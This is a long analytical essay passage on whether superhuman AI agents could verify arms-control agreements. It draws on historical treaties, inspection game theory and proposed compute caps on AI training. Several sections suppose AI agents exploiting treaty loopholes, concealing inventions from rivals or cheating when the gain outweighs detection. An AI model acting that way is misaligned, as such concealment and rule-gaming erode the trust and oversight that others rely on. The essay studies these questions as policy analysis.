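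Ward (2004) argues in *The BWC Protocol* that the talks would have failed even without the American rejection. The negotiators needed consensus, and Washington suspected several participating states, including Russia, China and Iran, of having biological weapons programmes. The convention bans biological agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, so whether an activity is legal depends on its purpose. Russia wanted to replace this test with fixed quantities and presume that any facility holding less was compliant. Russia and China both opposed investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks. Iran insisted on changes to export controls, and the Western countries could not agree on how closely to copy the chemical weapons treaty.

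Ward, who had been deputy head of the American delegation, had some reason to spread the blame. More than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states had just backed the chairman's draft as the basis for an agreement, though some of them had attacked important parts of it that spring. The chairman saw no point in continuing without the United States, which had one of the world's largest biotechnology industries, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Weapons Convention*. Members are still discussing verification. In August 2026 it was one of seven topics before a working group with only five negotiating days left, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

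Superhuman inspectors could keep track of the tens of thousands of facilities Mahley describes, but they could do less about governments that had something to hide and a veto over the rules. Ward also raises a technical difficulty that more inspectors would not remove, which is that a state no longer needs to stockpile biological agents. Once it decides to use them, it can take over legitimate plants and grow starter cultures into substantial quantities within days. Until then it has no weapon, only a latent capability to build one quickly.

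### Four questions about one factory

Suppose a superhuman agent had inspected Al Hakam in the early 1990s, when the plant was making insecticide. Its rival's dual-use problem comes down to four questions:

- What is this plant?
- What is it doing now?
- How fast could its owner switch it to making weapons?
- What will its owner choose to do later?

An agent with enough sensors inside a plant could establish what the plant is and what it is currently doing. It would probably need that inside access. In 1967, an American official remarked that intelligence could often locate nuclear facilities, but that it was usually impossible to know what went on in them without inspection.

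An agent could also mostly work out how quickly the owner could switch to military use by calculating how long it takes to clean the tanks, grow a new culture and dry the product. It might still be wrong if the owner had hidden a starter culture elsewhere or thought of a shortcut that the agent had not.

Even a perfect inspection of a plant cannot reveal how its owner will use it if the owner has not yet decided. Several sources told the Iraq Survey Group that the insecticide work at Al Hakam had been a cover for keeping the plant's equipment and capability. Witnesses or documents could reveal that plan. But whether Iraq would have gone back to making anthrax there depended partly on events that had not happened yet.

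Suppose two owners run identical plants. One would never make a weapon, and the other would make one if it feared an invasion. A rival thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it faces the second owner. After a perfect inspection, the chance is still 10 per cent, because the inspection would find the same things under either owner.

Inspection helps if the owner's intentions have shaped the plant. If nine in ten owners who plan to make weapons install an unnecessarily fine dryer, and one in twenty of the others do, then finding such a dryer raises the probability that an owner plans to make weapons from 10 per cent to 67 per cent. Finding none lowers it to about 1 per cent. But an owner that expects superhuman inspectors will leave the dryer out if it can add one later, and an owner that hasn't decided whether to make weapons has no plan for inspectors to detect.

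How much this uncertainty matters depends on how fast the plant can be switched. Suppose a rival needs 60 days to prepare a defence once it detects a switch. The table shows how many days the rival would have to spare between completing its defence and the weapon being ready. A negative number means the defence comes too late.

| Time needed to switch | Detection takes 30 days | Detection is instant |
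|---|---|---|
| 200 days | 110 | 140 |
| 80 days | −10 | 20 |
| 10 days | −80 | −50 |

With the slowest plant, the rival doesn't need to know what the owner will choose, because it has time to react. With the 80-day plant, it has enough time only if detection is better. With the 10-day plant, even instant detection would leave it too little time.

Nuclear agreements have depended on the switch from civilian to military use being fairly slow. The State Department concluded in 1968 that the countries with the most advanced civilian nuclear programmes would be the closest to a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of that year let them keep those programmes under inspection. West German officials worried that inspectors might steal industrial secrets, but they also saw a benefit in letting Moscow confirm that they were not building a bomb. The inspections were useful even though they could not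 show Moscow what a later German government would do.

### Computing power, energy and factories

The main assets of superhuman agents would probably be computing power, energy and general-purpose manufacturing, nearly all of it dual-use. Vaynman and Volpe rate semiconductors, high-performance computers, electricity and industrial manufacturing as highly integrated, with civilian and military uses that are hard to distinguish. Those ratings would put them in the dead zone for arms control, but Vaynman and Volpe left these technologies out of their test because none is a weapon in itself. No treaty limits them, but Vaynman and Volpe point out that states had little to gain from such limits. The lack of treaties is therefore little evidence of whether agents that did want limits could agree on them.

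Vaynman and Volpe also predict that efforts to control military AI will face insurmountable problems. They expect any signs of military use to lie deep in the code, where rivals could find them only with the kind of access that states refuse. They are extrapolating, since AI was not among the 24 technologies they studied. Superhuman agents would be much better at reading code, but they would still have to be willing to show their own to rivals.

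A data centre is easy to identify, and an agent with access to the computations could often tell what they were for. But the owner can change their purpose just by loading a different program. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, note that a state could update its software after the inspectors leave, far more quickly than it could build another missile. They suggest devices that monitor the software continuously, or chips that fix the permitted functions in hardware. Continuous monitoring could cause false alarms, because a rival might mistake an innocent update on the eve of a conflict for a violation.

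An agent that has designed a physical weapon still needs materials and a factory to build it, and getting them gives a rival time to respond. A cyberattack gives a rival less time, because the program is itself the weapon and doesn't need a factory.

Energy use reveals the scale of an activity better than its purpose. A rival that knows exactly how much electricity a site uses can rule out some large projects, but it cannot tell a permitted computation from a forbidden one of the same size.

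The Treaty of Versailles limited arms production in Germany after the First World War, and Allied inspectors had to separate general machinery from machinery meant especially for war. Many of the country's 7,000 factories could make both civilian and military goods, and one firm disguised its artillery production as railway work. The inspectors left much of the machine-tool industry intact, so they had to keep making surprise visits to check that nobody had converted it to make arms. Superhuman agents could watch every machine continuously. But if their factories were more flexible than German ones of the 1920s, the agents would have less warning of a switch to arms production.

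The best way to tell civilian from military uses is probably to look for something that weapons need and civilian uses mostly don't. Enriched uranium and plutonium come fairly close, which is one reason nuclear inspectors concentrate on them. Agents might find similar bottlenecks in other weapons, or they might cap total computing power, though a cap would create its own counting problems. Lamberth and Scharre suggest dropping the hard distinction in some cases. For example, states worried about swarms of autonomous drones could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they run.

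Vaynman and Volpe recommend limiting behaviour instead of capability. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 did this by banning the use of chemical and biological weapons but not their production. A rival can usually see an attack, but only once the damage is done, so such limits would be poor protection against a superhuman agent whose first attack might be decisive.

### Inspecting the owner's goals

If inspecting equipment cannot reveal how its owner will choose to use it, a rival might try to inspect the owner's goals instead. The United States did something similar with the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which it trusted partly because it misjudged what the Soviet Union wanted. Better intelligence might have corrected that mistake, but a state's goals are spread among many officials, and its next government may have different ones.

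An agent with goals of its own is more promising to inspect, because whatever determines its choices is somewhere in its software. But a rival could rely on reading that software only if it was what controlled the factory and nobody else could take over. The rival would also have to understand the agent well enough to predict what it would do in situations that have never arisen. And the agent's goals would have to last, even though it may learn, rewrite itself or build a successor.

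Knowing the goals may still not be enough. Two fearful agents that would both rather nobody had the weapon can safely wait only while switching from civilian to military use is slow. If switching takes only days, each may switch because it thinks the other is about to, even though both have read each other's goals correctly. Each needs to know what rule the other will follow as circumstances change, and that the other cannot drop the rule later. Reading the other's code might provide this knowledge, but only if the other can bind itself to the rule.

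When an agent runs a factory for a state, its goals matter only as far as the state depends on that agent. Suppose a rival inspects the agent and finds that it would refuse to make weapons. The state could still switch the factory to weapons production by replacing the agent with one that would obey. If replacing it took months, the refusal would delay the switch by months, and knowing about it would be useful to the rival. But the refusal would cause almost no delay if the state kept an obedient copy in storage.

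## Would agents that measure everything still need counting rules?

If the parties cap the total number of some dual-use item, they don't have to judge what each one is for, but they do have to agree on how to count them. Treaties rarely count the thing that worries the parties most. The United States and Russia feared each other's nuclear warheads, yet their treaties have mostly counted missiles, launchers and bombers, because satellites can photograph silos and airfields but not a small warhead stored in a bunker. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, defending New START, pointed out that national technical means could track the number of Russian bombers but not the number of warheads at their bases.

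A counting rule sets how many limited units, such as warheads, each visible object represents. Some counting rules were never meant to make up for poor measurement, so superhuman agents might still need them even if they could count the warheads themselves.

### One bomber, one warhead

Article II of the *New START Treaty* allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Under Article III, each warhead on a deployed missile counted as one, and so did each deployed heavy bomber, although a bomber could carry a maximum of 16 to 20 weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

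The first official figures under New START gave Russia 1,537 warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* notes that 76 of these were bombers, each counted as one warhead, which leaves 1,461 warheads on missiles. At 16 weapons each, the bombers could have carried 1,216, for a total of at most 2,677. The difference shows why the Federation of American Scientists (2010) called the rule "fake" counting.

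It is not obvious what an accurate count would have been. Neither side normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, so an inspector would usually have found none, but a bomber could carry up to 20. The treaty counted each bomber as one weapon, even though Article XI allowed inspectors to visit air bases and confirm how many nuclear weapons were actually on board.

### Missile types and ship tonnage

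START I, the US–Soviet treaty of 1991, counted missile warheads by type. The text, published by the U.S. State Department as *START Treaty*, gives each existing type of missile a fixed number of warheads, listed in a shared database. For a new type, the number was normally the most reentry vehicles that a missile of that type had carried in a flight test. A reentry vehicle is the casing that protects one warhead as it falls through the atmosphere. If a missile went through the motions of releasing a reentry vehicle without letting one go, that counted too. Each side had to broadcast the measurements from its tests and, with a few exceptions, could not encrypt them. The parties relied on flight tests, which they could observe, because they could not easily see inside every missile's nose.

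START I also let inspectors check that some missiles carried no more reentry vehicles than listed. New START counted the reentry vehicles actually on each missile, but its count for bombers was less exact than START I's.

| Treaty and bomber | Warheads counted | Maximum load |
|---|---|---|
| START I, American, with long-range cruise missiles | 10 | 20 |
| START I, Soviet, with long-range cruise missiles | 8 | 16 |
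| New START, either side | 1 | 16–20 |

The START I numbers applied to the first 150 American and the first 180 Soviet bombers of this kind. The treaty itself set the maximum loads of 20 and 16, so both governments knew how far the rule could undercount. The 150 American bombers counted as 1,500 warheads and could carry 3,000, while the 180 Soviet ones counted as 1,440 and could carry 2,880. The rule counted half of each side's maximum load and gave the two sides nearly equal totals, so it looks much more like a bargain than an estimate.

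The Washington Naval Treaty, printed in the records of the *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), capped the total tonnage of replacement capital ships at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Tonnage is only a rough guide to how well a ship can fight, but it is hard to hide. It also has to be defined, because a ship's weight depends on what is aboard. The treaty used "standard displacement", which included crew, ammunition, food and drinking water but not fuel.

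Leaving fuel out of the tonnage helped navies that had oceans to cross. If fuel had counted, a 35,000-ton battleship carrying 5,000 tons of it would have had only 30,000 tons left for guns, armour and everything else. Counting tons rather than ships also changed how the fleets compared. The treaty let Japan keep 10 capital ships and Britain 22, so Japan had 45 per cent of Britain's number but, because its ships were heavier on average, 52 per cent of Britain's tonnage.

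### What better measurement would change

Counting rules can substitute for a measurement nobody can make, define what one unit is, and divide the advantage between the parties. The flight-test rule was mainly a substitute for measurement. Agents that could see every warhead would not need it. States moved to counting the actual warheads on missiles, which suggests that they also drop such substitutes when they can.

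Agents that measure everything would still need definitions, because weighing something perfectly does not determine whether its fuel should count. Panda and McKeon warn AI specialists that definitions are annoying but critical. Superhuman agents would probably find definitions less annoying, since an agent could draft thousands of pages of them and check that they were consistent. Agents should agree almost at once on definitions that favor neither side, such as the number of pounds in a ton.

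The division of advantage is harder, because each party prefers the measure that makes its own forces look small. In principle, the parties can offset an unfavourable measure with a larger allowance, much as START I gave the Soviet Union a smaller count per bomber and more bombers. But the measure also determines which later improvements don't count against the limit. Under the Washington treaty, a navy could add fuel without using any of its tonnage allowance, and under New START, an air force could fit more weapons on each bomber without raising its count. A party that expects to improve a capability will want a measure that excludes it, while its rival will want that capability counted.

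Agents with full knowledge of each other's forces and plans should still be able to reach an agreement whenever it would produce a surplus, though they could disagree over which combination of measure and allowances to use. Bargaining over measures would therefore probably be shorter and better informed, but it would not disappear.

States can also use counting rules to make their arms cuts look larger, which independent agents would have no reason to do. The State Department's *Central Warhead and Delivery Vehicle Limits of the New START Treaty* advertised a warhead limit 74 per cent below that of START I and 30 per cent below that of the 2002 Moscow Treaty. The bomber rule made those cuts look larger than they were, and the New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* questioned whether the treaty would necessarily remove any warheads at all. A government that needs domestic support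 for a treaty may want such a rule even if its AI advisers can count perfectly.

### What would agents count?

Copies of a software agent can run at different speeds, so counting them, though they seem the natural unit, doesn't show how much computing power the agent uses. Suppose agent A runs 1,000 copies at normal speed, and agent B runs 100 otherwise identical copies at twenty times that speed. A has ten times as many copies, but B uses twice as much computing power. If both must accept the same cap, A will want it to be on computing power and B will want it to be on copies, even though neither is wrong about any fact.

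Energy is easier to measure from outside, but whoever has more efficient chips can do more computation with the same electricity. A cap on spending would have a similar weakness. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49 per cent more performance each year, so the computation possible on a fixed budget would keep growing.

Capability is closest to what the parties care about, but they have no agreed scale for it. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale. They gave each model a capability rating and each test a difficulty rating, and assumed that a model scores 50 per cent when the two are equal and more as its capability rises. They acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe a model. For example, Anthropic's Claude models did better than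 the scale predicted on a programming test, and several did worse than predicted on a test involving images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

Which models a cap banned would depend on which score it used. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall on an index built this way, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. A cap of 165 on the overall score would have banned Astra and allowed Fable, and the same cap on the software score would have done the reverse.

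AI companies have begun to argue about how to measure capability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want laboratories to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes, with safeguards required before each step up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring capability by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after pretraining, the first main stage of training. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the companies' scores are not comparable because each company tests its models on its own private code. He added that if a cap covers only pretraining, companies will put more into reinforcement learning, a later stage that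 rewards a model for good outputs.

Kaplan's figures support the second objection. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same pretraining score, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. This difference is a problem for the proposal regardless of who pointed it out. The lack of a common scale looks easier to fix, because the companies could agree on a shared test text and keep it out of their training data.

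Superhuman agents could test each other on far more tasks than any existing index includes. They would then have to decide how much each task should count, and an agent that excelled at cyberattacks would want cyberattacks to count for little.

### Passing a compute cap without breaking it

Computing power is probably the easiest of these units to verify, since training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and monitoring those above 10²². This would be a severe cap, since the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

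Suppose two parties want to prevent a capability that currently takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and they cap training at 10²⁴ FLOP to leave a tenfold margin. Better algorithms and data reduce the computation needed for a given capability. If they reduce it by a factor of *g* each year, the forbidden capability takes 10²⁵ ÷ *g*ᵗ FLOP after *t* years. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10 for *g*, with an 80 per cent chance that it lies between 2 and 50.

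| Yearly gain | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after two years | Time until it fits under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 years |
| 10× | 10²⁴ | 10²³ | 1 year |
| 50× | 2 × 10²³ | 4 × 10²¹ | 7 months |

Under the best-guess estimate, a party that has always obeyed the cap can train the forbidden capability after a year. With the fastest gains, by the end of the second year the training run is too small even to require monitoring. A perfect count of every operation would find no violation in either case. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that proving a model used fewer than a certain number of operations does not show that the limit achieves its purpose.

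The estimates of *g* are shaky. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses a weighted average to get about 60× a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the main improvements save far more computation in large training runs than in small ones. From its results, Epoch AI calculates a gain of only 2.23× a year for runs of 10²³ FLOP, which would make the cap last almost three years. If much of the measured progress has come from scaling up, a cap that stops scaling may also slow the gains. But these figures describe years when humans did most of the research, and superhuman agents might find improvements much faster.

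The obvious remedy is to keep lowering the cap, and Baker suggested in 2023 that any such threshold should change as algorithms improve. If algorithms improved tenfold each year, the cap would have to fall to 10²³ after one year and 10²² after two to keep the original margin. But the parties would need to know how fast algorithms were improving, and the party with the best methods would have to reveal how good they were.

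One agent would also have to accept a rule that worked against it. Suppose A's methods are four times as efficient as B's. Under an equal cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on raw computation, A can train a model that would take B 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Even if they agree on these numbers, A will want to cap raw computation, and B will want to cap effective compute, which is computation multiplied by efficiency. B's rule would limit A to 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP of raw computation.

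Scher and colleagues admit that models trained at their cap would become more capable, perhaps much more. Their draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence and lets the parties change the thresholds. They would check the research ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers. These methods suit human laboratories, where someone may feel guilty about breaking the ban, but they would work less well on an agent that worked only with copies of itself.

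Another gap concerns what counts as training. One model can learn from the outputs of another, which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the capability of an older model, BERT, using 3 per cent of the computation. Unless the older model's training counts, a party can get most of a large model's capability while counting only the computation used to train a small one. If it does count, the parties have to decide how much of it to assign to each model that learned from the older one.

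A cap on perplexity would avoid part of the problem, because more efficient pretraining directly improves the score. A METR researcher whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* prefers it to a compute cap for roughly this reason. But a perplexity cap would not count reinforcement learning, so it would not limit gains made that way.

### Cases the text does not cover

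Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not specify what should happen in every possible situation. All arms-control treaties are incomplete, but some of their gaps are easier to foresee than others.

The Washington treaty limited each country's total tonnage of aircraft carriers but defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so smaller carriers did not count towards the limit. In 1930 the parties closed this gap in the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, which redefined a carrier to include ships of any displacement. The negotiators could have seen the problem in 1922 without predicting any new technology. A superhuman agent would find such gaps quickly by searching the draft for the easiest way around every clause.

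Drafters have usually dealt with new technologies by agreeing on a procedure. The Washington treaty scheduled a conference after eight years to consider technical and scientific developments. New START let either side raise a "new kind" of strategic arm before a joint commission, but did not specify what would happen if they disagreed. START I also provided a default. If a missile had a fundamentally new kind of front section, the parties had to agree on whether one of the warhead-counting formulas applied to it. Until they agreed, the missile was counted as carrying the most reentry vehicles that its type had carried in a test, and each side could have no more than two such types. Agents could write many more default rules like this, so that an unforeseen technology would not leave them without a rule.

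How much foresight would help depends on how fast the parties invent ways around the text, because a party needs only one loophole that the drafters missed. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a treaty has 20 loopholes and the drafters have a 95 per cent chance of anticipating each one, independently of the others. They then have a 36 per cent chance of anticipating all 20. Better drafters, with a 99 per cent chance of anticipating each, would have an 82 per cent chance. But if the parties are also more inventive, and there are now 100 loopholes, the chance drops back to 37 per cent.

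Foresight is also least useful against the parties' own inventions. A drafter who can describe an invention well enough to regulate it has already done much of the inventing. An agent that has done so may prefer to keep quiet and sign a treaty that omits the invention, and its rival, though equally intelligent, may not have explored the same idea. Both agents will probably keep improving after they sign, so an agent looking for loopholes five years later may be far more capable than the agents that wrote the treaty.

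A broader rule would have fewer gaps. The parties could ban any system able to disable the other's defences, including designs nobody had thought of when the rule was written. But someone would have to judge whether a new system had that ability, and its inventor would have a reason to deny it. The Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk, because an activity's legality under it depends on the activity's purpose, which members dispute. A computer that checked the contract would not solve the problem by itself, since it would enforce the text as written, including any gaps.

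Agents could also leave the gaps and revise the text often, perhaps every day instead of every eight years. That would work well for surprises that help neither side. But when one agent has invented something the treaty does not cover, the revision would take away an advantage the agent holds legally, so it will ask for something in return or refuse.

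## Would cheating stop if it were certain to be detected?

An agent that knows its rival will see everything will still break an agreement openly if it expects the weapon to be worth more than what it loses when the rival responds. The ambitious agent described earlier preferred to build even when it was certain that its rival had kept the promise, but in that example it faced no consequences. Certain detection may stop a cheater if the loss is large enough and the other side will impose it.

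### What a cheater stands to lose

Coe and Vaynman model arms control as a deal between A, which watches, and B, which could arm. Time runs in periods, and in each period the two sides divide something worth 1. Under the deal B stays unarmed, and in return A gives it a larger share than it would otherwise get. If A catches B arming, the deal ends and both do whatever they would have done without one. That might mean war or an arms race, or A might put up with B's arming. Whether a closed deal can last depends on seven quantities:

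- δ is the weight that both sides give to the next period compared with this one, and is a little below 1.
- *k* is what one period of arming costs B.
- λ is the chance that one period of arming succeeds.
- τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. A always notices a success.
- *W* is what B can expect from a conflict once it is armed, and A must then concede at least this much to avoid one.
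- *V* is what B gets if A catches it and the deal ends.
- *S* is the surplus from the deal, counting both sides together.

B's share in the current period is the same whether it cheats or not, so only the future affects its choice. Let *D* be what the deal is worth to B from the next period on. If B complies, it expects δ*D*. If it cheats, it pays *k* and then gets *W* if it succeeds, *V* if it fails and A notices, and *D* if it fails and A does not notice. So B complies if

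δ*D* ≥ −*k* + δ[λ*W* + (1 − λ)(τ*V* + (1 − τ)*D*)].

Collecting the terms in *D* on the left, and measuring everything from *V*, turns this into

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)](*D* − *V*) ≥ −*k* + δλ(*W* − *V*).

The difference *D* − *V* is B's reward for keeping the deal. A can offer at most the whole surplus, because if it offered more it would do better with no deal. Replacing *D* − *V* with *S* gives Coe and Vaynman's condition for a closed deal:

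δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ(*W* − *V*).

The right-hand side is B's temptation, which is its expected gain from arming minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the reward B risks. B loses that reward if the attempt succeeds, because A then sees the weapon, or if the attempt fails and A detects it.

Suppose δ is 0.95, so a prize of 1 in every period is worth 20 in total. Without a deal the two sides would fight, leaving A with 15 and B with 1, so *S* is 4. An armed B could expect 11, so *W* − *V* is 10. Arming costs B 0.05 per period. The table shows how good A's monitoring has to be for different values of λ.

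| Chance that one period of arming succeeds (λ) | B's temptation | Detection chance needed (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.425 | 0.065 |
| 0.2 | 1.85 | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | 3.75 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 4.70 | no value is enough |

With slow arming, A needs to catch only about one failed attempt in fifteen to deter B, because B would need 20 periods on average to succeed and A would have a new chance to catch it in each one. At λ = 0.5, even certain detection would not deter B, because B puts at most 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 at risk, which is less than its temptation of 4.7.

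Coe and Vaynman nevertheless conclude that if monitoring reveals only whether B is arming, a deal is always possible, however tempting cheating is and however slowly A responds. B can let A see more until τ is high enough, and τ never has to reach 1. They argue that with perfect monitoring, if B cheated, it would arm just as fast as it would have without a deal, and A would respond just as slowly, so the deal would leave A no worse off militarily.

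The last row of the table doesn't contradict them, because their model assumes short periods and therefore a small λ. The assumption matters most where A would have attacked at once without a deal. By making a deal, A holds off and gives B a head start of one period. That head start is worth little if λ is 0.05, but if λ is 0.5, B will have the weapon half the time before A can respond.

The length of a period depends on how quickly A can notice and respond. An even chance of success over a year equals a chance of about 5.6 per cent each month. If A could respond monthly instead of yearly, it would need only about a 9 per cent chance of detecting each month's attempt. Superhuman agents might respond faster than governments do, but they might also arm faster, especially where arming requires only loading a different program.

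### Inspecting at random

Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring costs nothing to carry out. If it isn't free, the inspector may be tempted to skip it. In *Inspection games in arms control* (1996), Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues model this sort of problem as a game between an inspector and an inspected party that may gain by breaking a legal obligation.

In a simple version, an inspection always detects a violation but lowers the inspector's payoff by *c* = 1. An undetected violation lowers the inspector's payoff by *d* = 20 and raises the violator's by *g* = 4. A caught violator loses *p* = 12. In each cell of the table, the inspector's payoff comes first.

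| | Other side complies | Other side violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspect** | −1, 0 | −1, −12 |
| **Don't inspect** | 0, 0 | −20, 4 |

If the inspector always inspected, the other side would always comply, and the inspector would be wasting money. If the inspector then stopped, the other side would start to violate. In the only equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, both sides choose at random. The inspector will do this only if inspecting and not inspecting leave it equally well off on average, so the violation rate must be *c*/*d* = 1/20, or 5 per cent. The other side will do this only if it gains nothing on average by violating, so the inspection rate must be *g*/(*g* + *p*) = 4/16, or 25 per cent.

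Each side's rate depends on the other side's payoffs, so tripling the penalty to 36 would not reduce violations. The inspector would inspect 10 per cent of the time instead of 25, and the violation rate would stay at 5 per cent. Better inspections would reduce violations. If an inspection had only a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, the inspector would inspect 50 per cent of the time in equilibrium and the violation rate would be 10 per cent, so perfecting the technology halves both rates. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, calls such results paradoxes of information. One of them is that better verification technology gets less use.

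Lowering the inspection cost *c* reduces violations too. If *c* falls from 1 to 0.1, the violation rate falls from 5 to 0.5 per cent, and it approaches zero as *c* does. The inspection rate stays at 25 per cent while *c* is above zero. At zero, the inspector loses nothing by inspecting all the time. If a superhuman agent could watch its rival at almost no cost, the rival would therefore commit almost no violations in this game.

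An inspector that can commit itself in advance does even better. If it announces that it will inspect 26 per cent of the time, and the other side believes it, the expected payoff from violating is 0.74 × 4 − 0.26 × 12 = −0.16, so the other side complies. The inspector loses only 0.26 on average, compared with 1 in the game without commitment, and the other side is no worse off. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), von Stengel calls this inspector leadership and imagines a roulette wheel that determines whether an inspection takes place, with odds the other side can check. The inspector needs the wheel to make its commitment believable, because once the other side has decided to comply, the inspector would rather save the money than inspect.

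*Putting the Other Side "On Notice" Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control* (Kilgour and Brams, 1992) reaches a similar result. In its model, certain compliance is never an equilibrium when the two sides move at the same time. An inspector that moves first and can commit to a strategy gets certain compliance if its inspections are reliable enough. With the numbers above, they must catch at least 25 per cent of violations, because below that a violation would be profitable even under constant inspection.

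Commitment achieves less if the inspector can run out of inspections, as it could have under the annual quotas in the test-ban talks. Suppose the inspector has one inspection to use over two months, and the other side can see when it has been used. The inspector's best option is to commit to a 20 per cent chance of inspecting in the first month. The other side then complies until the inspection is used. But if that happens in the first month, the other side can safely violate in the second, so a violation still occurs one time in five. If the inspector were less likely to inspect in the first month, the other side would violate then instead. Even if inspections were cheap, the inspector could still run out of them if the inspected party insisted on a quota, perhaps to protect its secrets.

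### Iklé's question

All these results depend on the assumption that a violator loses something when it is caught. Suppose inspection is constant and perfect, but a detected violator loses 12 only with probability *r* and otherwise keeps its gain of 4. If *r* is below 25 per cent, 4(1 − *r*) is greater than 12*r*, so a violator expects to gain more than it loses even though it is certain to be detected.

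In January 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé asked in the journal Foreign Affairs, "After detection—what?" The negotiators of the day were arguing about seismometers and inspection quotas, but Iklé thought that a potential violator would care more about the consequences of being caught. It might discourage its victim from reacting, get around the reaction or simply absorb it. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, had already divided the possible consequences into four kinds:

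- World opinion turns against the violator.
- The injured country reacts politically.
- The injured country takes military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement.
- The injured country goes further and punishes the violator.

Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. According to Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, he also thought that economic and political sanctions would worry a cautious violator more than an adventurous one, and that the injured country might drop them to protect long-term policies it cared about more. He considered restoring the military balance a weak deterrent too, because a violator that expected nothing worse could reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". It might get away with cheating, and if it didn't, it would be back where it started.

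He therefore thought that deterrence required the injured country to go beyond restoration and make a "double sacrifice", by paying for a larger defence effort and accepting the danger of a faster arms race. He doubted that democracies would do so.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, by contrast, losing the deal can be enough to deter cheating. They show that in a closed deal, A cannot credibly threaten B with anything worse. The disagreement is partly about how much the deal is worth. If it produces a large surplus, a cheater that loses its share is much worse off than before, so the two sides are not "even." If the surplus is small, Iklé is right that the violator risks little by trying. In the example with λ = 0.05, cutting *S* from 4 to 0.4 would leave B with a temptation of 0.425 and at most 0.38 to lose, so no amount of monitoring would support the deal.

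Superhuman agents would not forget a violation, which removes one of Iklé's reasons for pessimism if they act for themselves. They might still decide that responding wasn't worth it.

### Violations that outlasted their detection

The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk was far too large to hide, and *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) concludes that the Soviet government built it expecting detection. Former officials say that a site at Norilsk would have complied with the treaty, but that building on permafrost there would have been difficult and expensive. They say Moscow knew that Krasnoyarsk broke the treaty and doubted that Washington would treat it as more than a technical violation.

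An American satellite spotted the radar in the summer of 1983. Soviet negotiators said it was for tracking objects in space, and argued that nobody could judge its compliance until it was running. Katayev (1986), a Soviet official, acknowledged in an internal note that it contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inward.

President Reagan asked the Pentagon in 1985 to study possible responses to Soviet violations. In May 1986 he announced that the United States would continue its existing missile and missile-defence programmes, speed up a new cruise missile and stop observing limits from earlier agreements. None of these steps responded specifically to the Krasnoyarsk radar. In March 1987 he told Congress that compliance with past agreements was an essential condition for new ones, but nine months later he signed the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles while the radar still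 stood. In 1988, five years after the radar's discovery, the Pentagon was still leading a study of "appropriate and proportionate responses", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

The Soviet Union stopped construction in October 1988 and agreed the following September to take the radar down. By then the United States had made this a condition for concluding a treaty on strategic weapons, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Dismantling began only in May 1990, according to the newspaper's *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990). Koch and colleagues credit both American persistence and Mikhail Gorbachev's wish for better relations with the West, but a single case cannot show which mattered more. The case fits Coe and Vaynman's view that a violator may give way to keep the benefits of a deal, though here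 the benefits came from a future treaty and the process took nearly seven years.

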